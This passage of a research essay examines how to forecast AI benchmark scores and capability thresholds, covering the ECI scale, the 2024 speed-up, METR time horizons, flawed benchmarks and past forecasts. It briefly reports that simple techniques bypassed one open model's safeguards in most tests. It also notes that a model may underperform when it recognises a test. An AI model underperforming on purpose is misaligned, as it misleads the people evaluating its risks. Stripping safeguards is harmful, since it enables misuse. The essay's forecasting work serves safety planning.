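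Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected cyber defenders in April 2026, provides a partial test of lag-based forecasting. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with similar abilities had arrived. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits on its own, but it scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, below Mythos Preview's 165. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether catching up means reaching a score or gaining a particular ability.

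Large jumps by the leaders are another risk. AISI warned that its lag of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Adding that lag to GPT-5.5's release date gives a window of 23 August to 23 November 2026 for open models to match it. Two-thirds of the way through that window, Mantell and Stewart found that the best open-weight model was still two points behind GPT-5.5 on the cyber index.

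### The leader has no one to follow

A lag forecast can't cover scores that the leaders haven't reached. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's scale with 368 and the best open-weight model had 337, so the method can estimate when an open-weight model will reach 368 but not when any model will reach 400. Fable 5.2 was out by 11 November, when Bogaart and colleagues reported its record on the ECI. Adding Raschka's launch lags of 64 to 175 days to that date suggests that an open-weight model will reach 368 between mid-January and early May 2027.

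The forecast horizon also shrinks as followers catch up. By Epoch's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini. During those weeks, a forecaster had no stronger model's scores to use as a guide to the follower's next results. Predicting the frontier requires other evidence, such as the leaders' past trend or the histories of older benchmarks.

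The lag is more useful for planning what to do after a closed model shows a dangerous ability. AISI describes it as the time cyber defenders have to prepare before the same ability becomes available in models whose safeguards users can remove. GLM-5.3's safeguards were already weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A lag forecast can help defenders estimate how long they will have to prepare, but not when that time will begin.

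## Changes in pace and in measurement that spoil the match

Older benchmarks and the leaders' past results are good guides to the frontier only if progress continues at its earlier pace and the scores keep measuring the same thing. Since 2024, the pace has roughly doubled on several measures, and researchers have revised or retired some of the tests behind them.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

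A change of pace is hard to see on a single benchmark. Epoch AI explains that a weak model and an even weaker one both score about 0%, and two very strong models both score about 100%. A benchmark can compare only models that score between these extremes, and AI models pass through that range quickly. For example, Ho and colleagues note that the original GPT and the far more capable GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

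The ECI gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. An S-curve links them to the score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

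| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores from 41 benchmarks. It can do this because different benchmarks have some models in common. If one model has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark puts both models and all three benchmarks on the same scale. The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

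A common scale lets a forecaster compare generations of models that never took the same test. It also lets the forecaster tell whether scores on a benchmark are climbing quickly because the models are improving fast or because the benchmark has a steep slope.

An overall score can hide differences between domains. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee of Epoch AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI also warns that scores can shift slightly whenever it refits the index, even for models with no new results. By November 2026, Astra's overall score was 169. At the recent pace, those three points equal about 11 weeks of progress.

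### The break of September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, trained to work through a problem before answering. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, improved by only 6 points a year.

The table extends the non-reasoning trend and compares it with the reasoning trend.

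| Date | Non-reasoning trend, extended | Reasoning trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 |
| 12 September 2025 | 139.0 | 151.5 | 12.5 |
| 12 September 2026 | 145.4 | 165.6 | 20.2 |

A forecast based on the older pace would have been 12.5 points too low after one year and about 20 after two. The last row is partly a projection, because Epoch fitted the reasoning trend to models released up to June 2026. The older trend reaches 150 in June 2027, 22 months after GPT-5 reached it in August 2025.

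A forecaster working in early September 2024 could have done even worse, because half of the ten models behind the non-reasoning trend came out later. A line through the other five rises by only 2.3 points a year and would have been 20 points too low after one year. But four of those five models came out within four months of each other, so they are a weak basis for a trend. Ho and colleagues' forecast from the same month, on an earlier version of the scale, fell only slightly short. They dated the break to spring 2024, before the first reasoning models, and found that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. The size and timing of the break therefore depend on the data and the method.

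A change in the pace of progress can spoil even a perfect match. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, scores take about 2.2 years to climb from 20% to 80% if model capability rises 6 points a year, but only 11 months if it rises 14. If progress has sped up from 6 points to 14, a forecast based on an older benchmark with the same difficulty and slope would be more than a year too late.

### How general the speed-up was

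Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developed the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against later scores, then added one more release and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by the errors in their predictions for the next six months.

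On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them. The second line was two to three times as steep as the first. Several curves that keep accelerating fit almost as well. These tests are therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but they don't show whether it then continued at a new steady pace or kept getting faster, a difference that is small over one year and large over five.

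WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. A forecaster who assumes the same speed-up for skills that are harder to check could predict dates that are too early.

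The pace may have changed again since. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Epoch's reasoning trend had projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. If the trend still held, a score that high had roughly a one-in-twenty chance, and it put the frontier about five months ahead of the projection. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart caution that it is "just one data point". Epoch had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

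### Whether the search can adapt

A defender of analogue forecasting could reply that the search doesn't have to assume the old pace. If it matches on recent speed, it will pair a fast-rising benchmark with other fast-rising ones, whatever their dates.

Under the ECI formula, a benchmark's score on the logit scale rises each year by its slope times the yearly gain in ECI. A benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI would rise by about 1.3 a year at the old pace (0.21 × 6), and one as shallow as WeirdML would rise by about 1.1 a year at the new pace (0.08 × 14). The two curves would look much alike, so the older benchmark's history could be a useful guide to the new one even though they rose for different reasons. It would stop being useful if the pace changed again.

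Matching on time since release also helps because a benchmark published after September 2024 has no scores from the slow period to distort the search. But scores on the older benchmarks in the library rose at the slower pace for their first years, so the forecaster would still have to match on speed or leave those benchmarks out.

Either approach requires some data from the new period first. The table shows the pace that a straight-line fit would have given at different dates. The fits include only reasoning models that set ECI records and use Epoch's scores as of September 2026.

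| Latest model included | Number of models | Fitted pace, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 2 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3 | 14 |
| o3, April 2025 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 | 14 |

Three models over six and a half months were enough to estimate the pace correctly. But this calculation relies on hindsight, because the forecaster had to know that a new period had begun and that earlier models were no longer relevant.

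Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a forecaster could detect such a change. In simulated data where progress suddenly doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. If there were a one-in-five chance that the pace had doubled, and the method always detected a doubling, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. On the actual scores, the method would have raised no alarm, because the speed-up of 1.95 times was just below its threshold of two.

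METR's original report on time horizons noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the estimate was based on only six data points. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that later models confirmed the faster trend, with the time horizon doubling about every three and a half months.

Analogue forecasters have to wait longer than people who extend a trend line, because they need to see both the matching stretch and what came after it. If they match three quarterly scores and forecast four quarters ahead, each analogue needs seven scores, which cover 18 months. If the first score is from the end of September 2024, the earliest analogue from the new period is complete at the end of March 2026. About seven months later, Fable 5.2 raised the possibility that the pace had changed again.

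Forecasters could avoid the wait by speeding up the old histories, for example by dividing their times by 2.3, the ratio of 14 to 6. But they would need a good estimate of the new pace, and the forecast would then depend mostly on the trend line rather than the analogues.

### When a new version changes the scale

A new version of a test can make the pace of progress appear to change when it hasn't. In August 2026 Costa audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts, covering 62 selected models and 12 benchmark versions. Costa originally aimed to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but concluded that the public record couldn't support this without strong additional assumptions.

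Only seven of the models had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no such estimate, including all of those from 2026. Because the estimate is missing for most frontier models, it is difficult to improve a match by including computing power in the distance calculation.

The audit also examined METR's update to its time-horizon tests. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The update considerably changed the results for unchanged models.

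| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Time horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

Starting from GPT-5, a forecaster would expect the time horizon to reach a 40-hour working week in about 22 months using the old version and 15 months using the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also switched testing software, but found this explained relatively little of the change. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were wide.

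Costa compared seven models across the two versions and estimated that one doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Old results therefore can't be converted by multiplying them all by the same number. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, so the change of scale accounts for most of the apparent speed-up. A library that joined old results for early models to new results for later ones would contain a false acceleration.

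One way to avoid this is to keep running the old test. METR also ran o3 and o4-mini on its original tasks to place them on the existing trend line, according to a comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*.

Costa also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a revision with different questions that require more reasoning and offer more answer options. Across six models, a one-unit gain on MMLU corresponded to a gain on MMLU-Pro of 0.98 units on the logit scale, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Scores on the two tests therefore seem to rise at about the same rate on the logit scale but not on the others. Six models are too few to be sure of this. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 models, and 31 for the METR comparison. Even exactly equal gains would not prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

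Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so an error in its method could affect most of the evidence at once. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one such error, and correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction is about six weeks of progress. METR adds that the results are becoming more sensitive to such modelling choices as models complete more of its tasks.

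### Wrong answers, leaked questions and test settings

Scores on two benchmarks can match even when the models' abilities on them differ, and faulty questions are one cause. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and automatic graders that reject "$4.00" because they expect "4".

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach, as on MMLU. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, that ceiling is about 90%, so a best score of 81% can rise by only about nine more points. On a benchmark without errors, the same score could rise by 19. A forecaster who matched the two would mispredict later progress.

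Another cause is leakage, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. A forecaster might match it to an older benchmark on which models could solve 60% of the questions without memorising any, and expect the same further progress, even though memorised answers don't help with the remaining questions.

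Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). A library that includes its scores has to treat those 18 months with caution. Faults like these don't seem rare. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight more benchmarks. Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

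Differences in how people run a test can also create false matches. The Decoder reported on an Epoch comparison in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the configuration. Common testing packages word the prompts differently and use different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On SWE-bench Verified, scores also depend on the software that gives the model its tools. In the invented library of three benchmarks, the closest was 1.7 points from the new series and the furthest was 6.7. A six-point error in a single quarter could easily have changed which one was closest.

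Forecasters can reduce this problem by using only scores that one organisation measured in the same way, but that would shrink an already small library.

### Developers respond to the benchmarks people watch

Unlike the weather, AI developers respond to being measured. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies and found that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development and that commercial competition often leads developers to prioritize record scores. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) observes that raising scores is expensive but much better understood than creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

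A change in how much developers care about a benchmark weakens the assumption that scores that start out similar will stay similar. Suppose two benchmarks are equally hard and have had the same scores for three quarters. Companies then start quoting one of them in launch announcements and training their models for it, while few people pay attention to the other. Their scores will probably diverge, and a forecaster could not have predicted this from the earlier scores without also knowing which benchmark was about to become important to developers.

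Attention can also move away from a benchmark, for example once it has a reputation for errors. A published forecast could itself affect progress if developers see that a rival is predicted to reach a certain score soon and decide to get there first.

Training for popular tests also makes it less clear what a correct forecast of scores implies about a model's ability to do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee. Someone could correctly predict the month of the next ECI record and still be wrong about when a model will be able to do that work.

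## How dated forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

An analogue forecast of AI scores is worth making only if it is more accurate than the forecasts people already make. The outcomes of several of those forecasts were known by late 2026. In a large survey at the start of 2025, the typical forecast missed the year-end score by about ten percentage points on average. Forecasts for 2026 often missed by much more, mostly because they were too low.

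### Forecasts from fitted curves

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) compares six formulas for predicting a model's benchmark score. Three start from the model's release date and three from the computing power used to train it. In each group, one formula predicts the score directly, and the other two first predict the model's general ability, then convert that into a score. One of these two measures ability with a single number summarising results on many benchmarks, and the other uses Elo ratings, which come from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

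For the direct formulas, the researchers kept only frontier models, those that no earlier model (or none trained with less computing power) had outscored. They then fitted this curve:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b)))

Here y is the score, x is the release date or computing power, and a and b are constants. When x is the date, this is the logit trend line, and analogue forecasts would have to be more accurate than it. The trend line assumes a ceiling of 100% and a constant pace.

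A backtest of the formulas covered 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses, ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. Even an 8-point error is large for the shortest test periods, which lasted two months.

The researchers then forecast scores on harder benchmarks for AI agents, using the method they judged best, which predicts Elo rating from release date and then score from Elo rating. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, they predicted that the best agents would reach 87% by the beginning of 2026 (85% in another part of the paper). The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was four to six points too high. They had warned that the forecast might be too low, because it left out recent gains from letting models use more computing power on each answer.

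An older test had smaller errors over a longer range. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted S-curves relating scores to computing power and predicted combined scores across a tenfold increase in computing power, with an average error of six points. At the growth rates Sarma and colleagues give, the computing power used for leading models grows tenfold in about 15 to 20 months. But the test assumed the forecaster knew how much computing power each model would use, and the method worked poorly when the only data came from weak models. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* similarly argues that extrapolation is more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent than for those it can barely do.

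### The survey for 2025

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict what the best scores on five benchmarks would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most respondents who worked in or studied AI had five years' experience or less. Half of all respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

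The skill scores in the table compare the median forecast with a persistence forecast. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
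|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points, while the persistence forecast missed by 30. The median forecast's error is a demanding standard for analogue forecasts, although it comes from only one year.

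SWE-bench Verified is the most relevant case because some respondents used an informal version of analogue forecasting. They predicted a score of about 90%, arguing that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve. Others expected fast progress because companies were training their models for this test. Epoch's analyst thought these arguments were broadly right and couldn't fully explain why the score fell short of the forecasts. Probably only 5% to 10% of the questions were flawed, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

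Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought the tasks would stay difficult and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others did so because they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, which might attract scrutiny.

The median forecast for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench was a rise of about 1.1 on the logit scale in a year. Scores rose by 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified and by 2.1 on Cybench. An analogue forecaster would have needed older benchmarks from which to predict that Cybench scores would rise about four times as fast.

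Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so individual forecasters judged their uncertainty fairly well. But everyone was predicting the same five results, so this is much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent forecasts would be.

The results also depended on how people measured the scores. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final one came from Epoch, whose tests had given o3 only 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. The final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven problems.

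### AI 2027 and Todd's review

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The actual best score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The forecast missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5. The best score was still 80.9% at the end of the year, so the predicted date was at least six months too early.

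The group then estimated that progress across all its numerical predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. This figure came from averaging by category. When the group weighted each prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, partly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

By autumn 2026, forecasts that had seemed bold were proving too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including some Todd made in August 2025.

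| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 6 hours | On track in October, by Todd's account |

Todd did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. These forecasts were higher than most people's. On the third measure, most forecasters expected models to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models did so in April.

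Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought about progress in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasting on a logit scale would have reduced the error but still left a large one. FrontierMath scores rose from 24% to 40.7% in 2025, and extending that pace on the logit scale gives about 55% by the end of September 2026. Starting instead from Epoch's lower score for o3 gives about 61%, and both figures are far below 94%. Epoch's current list of benchmarks includes old and new versions of FrontierMath, so a change in the test might explain part of the difference. An analogue forecast would also have been too low unless its library contained benchmarks where progress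 had sped up this sharply from about 40%.

### The dispute over an S-curve

Early in 2026, researchers disagreed about which curve to fit to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which means exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 record-setting models instead:

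h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's speed and timing. The fitted turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR, however, had said that an S-curve's turning point would be far in the future.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a theoretical model in which overall capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. If a new technology takes off as an older one levels off, the product can keep growing nearly exponentially, but it will level off after the last technology does. In their version with two technologies, base models had passed their turning point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Exponential growth would then require another breakthrough.

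They presented this as a plausible alternative and agreed that exponential growth might continue. They said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they didn't claim to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

The single S-curve's forecast proved too low almost immediately. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. Two months after this curve's turning point, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes, and the curve fitted the data closely, so its ceiling can't have been much above five hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the leading model in mid-January, Claude Opus 4.5, already had a time horizon of about five hours. That model wasn't among the 15 in the S-curve paper. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

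METR had revised its tests by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes. Raising the curve's ceiling in proportion gives about eight hours, still below the estimate for Opus 4.6. But the 95% confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this result alone didn't rule out an eight-hour ceiling.

Like the S-curve, the older exponential trend was too slow. Cotra, who had placed third in the 2025 survey, calculated that it implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra predicted 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, but by March expected more than 100 hours.

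No plateau appeared later in the year either. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models were weaker on tasks that required judgement.

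### What the dispute shows about choosing a curve

Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves rather than to their logarithms. A 20-minute error then counts the same whether the horizon is two minutes or two hours, so the newest models largely determine the curve. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but METR had minimised errors on the logarithmic scale. The S-curve also had an extra parameter, and both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair.

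The formula also shows why the ceiling is so hard to estimate from early data. While the horizon is far below its ceiling, the S-curve is almost the same as

h ≈ γ·e^(δ₂) · e^(δ₁d)

Only the product γ·e^(δ₂) affects the fit, so doubling the ceiling and delaying the turning point to compensate gives nearly the same curve. A small slowdown among the last few models can then determine the estimated ceiling. Refitting the curve with each of those models left out in turn would show how much the estimate depends on them.

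Even the choice of scale is open to question. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI progressed from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the roughly straight line of the ECI and the exponential rise of the time horizon are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the shape of a graph alone whether AI is progressing steadily or accelerating.

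The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that shift equals about five months of progress, so a forecast can have the right doubling time and still miss the date by months.

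Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the paper with repeated forecasts that solar power growth and the fall in birth rates would soon end. Those forecasts are useful warnings, but the post includes them because they failed. It also describes the airspeed record, which did level off, at about 3,500 km/h.

For a trend whose causes are unknown, the post suggests Lindy's law, the assumption that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. One version says that a trend that has lasted t years has this chance of lasting at least s more:

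P = t / (t + s)

If the AI trend began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, and the rule gives a 22% chance that it would end within two more. If it began with the change of pace in September 2024, it was only about a year and a half old in early 2026, and the chance rises to 57%. The rule's reliability therefore depends on the choice of starting date. A library of past series could give a better estimate by showing how often similar rises levelled off within two years.

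### A backtest of analogue forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a backtest of analogue forecasts of frontier scores. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), one of the nearest studies, predicts how a fixed model will do on newer test material, so it doesn't test forecasts of frontier scores. Across 19 models and 12 datasets, using only the latest year's score reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging the scores from all earlier years. With monthly data, every forecasting method that modelled the series over time did better still.

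*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether scores can be predicted from written descriptions of benchmarks. GPT-5's predictions were off by almost 15 points on average, and methods based on the similarity of the descriptions were only slightly better than always predicting the overall mean. These results give little support for choosing analogues based on how similar the benchmarks' descriptions are.

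A proper backtest could work like this:

1. Pick a past date and remove every score that wasn't public by then.
2. Pick one benchmark to forecast, and take it and all its other versions out of the library.
3. Use analogues to forecast its best score two and four quarters later, and the probability that it will have passed 90% by the end of each quarter.
4. Make the same forecasts with persistence, with a straight line fitted to the benchmark's own scores on the logit scale, and with the average path of the whole library.
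5. Repeat this for every benchmark and date, then compare the forecasts with what happened.

The first step requires each score's publication date. People often test an old model on a new benchmark, so a table sorted by model release date would include scores that nobody had at the time. Each history must also come from one version of a test. Costa argues that a defensible dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a test and a particular way of running it, so the forecast should specify both. Researchers should choose the length of the match, the number of analogues and other settings using only data from earlier dates.

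The average path is included because it beat the five nearest training runs in Zhao and colleagues' test when the library held no runs from the same source. If analogues beat the logit trend but not the average path, other benchmarks' histories are useful, but searching for the closest ones doesn't improve the forecast further.

For the value of the score, a suitable measure is

Skill = 1 − Σ|F − y| / Σ|P − y|

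F is the forecast, P is the persistence forecast and y is the actual score. Adding up the errors before dividing keeps the cases where the score didn't change, which Zhao and colleagues had to leave out.

Measuring the date error only for benchmarks that reached 90% would leave out the slow ones. The Brier score includes them. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability that a score has passed the threshold by the end of a quarter, and o is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better. In the invented example of three benchmarks, the analogues gave probabilities of 0%, 0%, 60%, 60% and 85% for the first five quarters. If the new benchmark passed 90% in the fourth quarter, their Brier score would be 0.11. Persistence would give 0% every quarter and score 0.40. Scoring the logit trend would also require probabilities, which the researchers could base on its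 past errors.

Epoch AI's data on 59 benchmarks and 264 models since 2023 could support a first attempt. But each analogue needs seven quarterly scores for a four-quarter forecast, so if the records start in March 2023, the first possible forecast date is the end of September 2024. For the outcome to be known by the end of September 2026, the last possible date is the end of September 2025. That leaves five quarterly forecast dates, and only two of the year-long forecasts don't overlap. Two-quarter forecasts would allow nine dates and five periods that don't overlap.

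Because benchmarks share model releases, the researchers should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole periods instead of individual benchmarks. With so few periods, the test could detect only a large advantage for analogues. Adding histories from before 2023 would help, as would publishing new forecasts before the outcomes are known, as Morel and colleagues did for COVID-19.

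## Forecasting when a capability threshold is reached

A correct forecast of a benchmark score is not enough to predict when a model will reach a capability threshold. Developers' safety policies mostly define these thresholds by what a model could help someone do, and a benchmark measures only part of that.

For biological weapons, a forecaster who took an expert-level test score as the capability threshold would have been about a year early. Experts average about 22% on a widely used test of practical virology knowledge. Anterola and colleagues list GPT-4o at about 30% in August 2024, when OpenAI rated the model below its "High" threshold. In their list, OpenAI first treated a model as High a year later, with GPT-5, and only as a precaution.

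Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the same test in September 2026, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's upper threshold for such weapons. In the model's system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient". Anthropic also relied on people who tried to plan with the model's help and found that the model rarely produced new ideas.

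Even tests that come closer to the threshold don't follow a smooth trajectory. Anthropic runs trials that compare how well people do with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, although extending the trend would have put it past the doubling. Anterola and colleagues caution that the trials were small and that a model may perform worse if it recognises a test.

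### Two steps, two errors

Forecasting the date of a threshold takes two steps. The forecaster predicts when models will reach each score, and also decides which score corresponds to the threshold. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the date is about

σ = √(σ₁² + (σ₂/v)²)

Here σ₁ is the typical error in dating a given score (in months), σ₂ is the typical error in choosing the score (in points), and v is the pace of progress (in points per month).

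Suppose a forecaster can predict when a given ECI score will be reached to within three months, but the score that corresponds to the capability threshold is uncertain by five points. At 14 points a year, five points take 4.3 months, so the combined error is 5.2 months. Halving the three-month error would reduce the total only to 4.5 months. Better analogues therefore help little while the score corresponding to the threshold remains this uncertain.

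The two errors may also be related. If developers train for the test, models will reach the chosen score sooner than predicted, but the score will be weaker evidence of the ability, so the errors partly cancel. If a new training method improves an ability that the test doesn't measure, a model could cross the threshold before it reaches the score.

Forecasters can allow for both possibilities by using probabilities. In the invented example of three benchmarks, there was a 60% chance that a model would score 90% within three quarters. Suppose a model with that score has a 50% chance of having the dangerous ability and, if no model reaches it, the best model has a 10% chance. The chance that some model has the ability by then is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. Even if a model were certain to reach the score, the chance would be only 50%.

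Public scores also arrive late. METR (2026) judged on 23 September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic released the model nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November. A threshold that covers internal use may apply throughout such a gap, even though the public frontier score has not changed.

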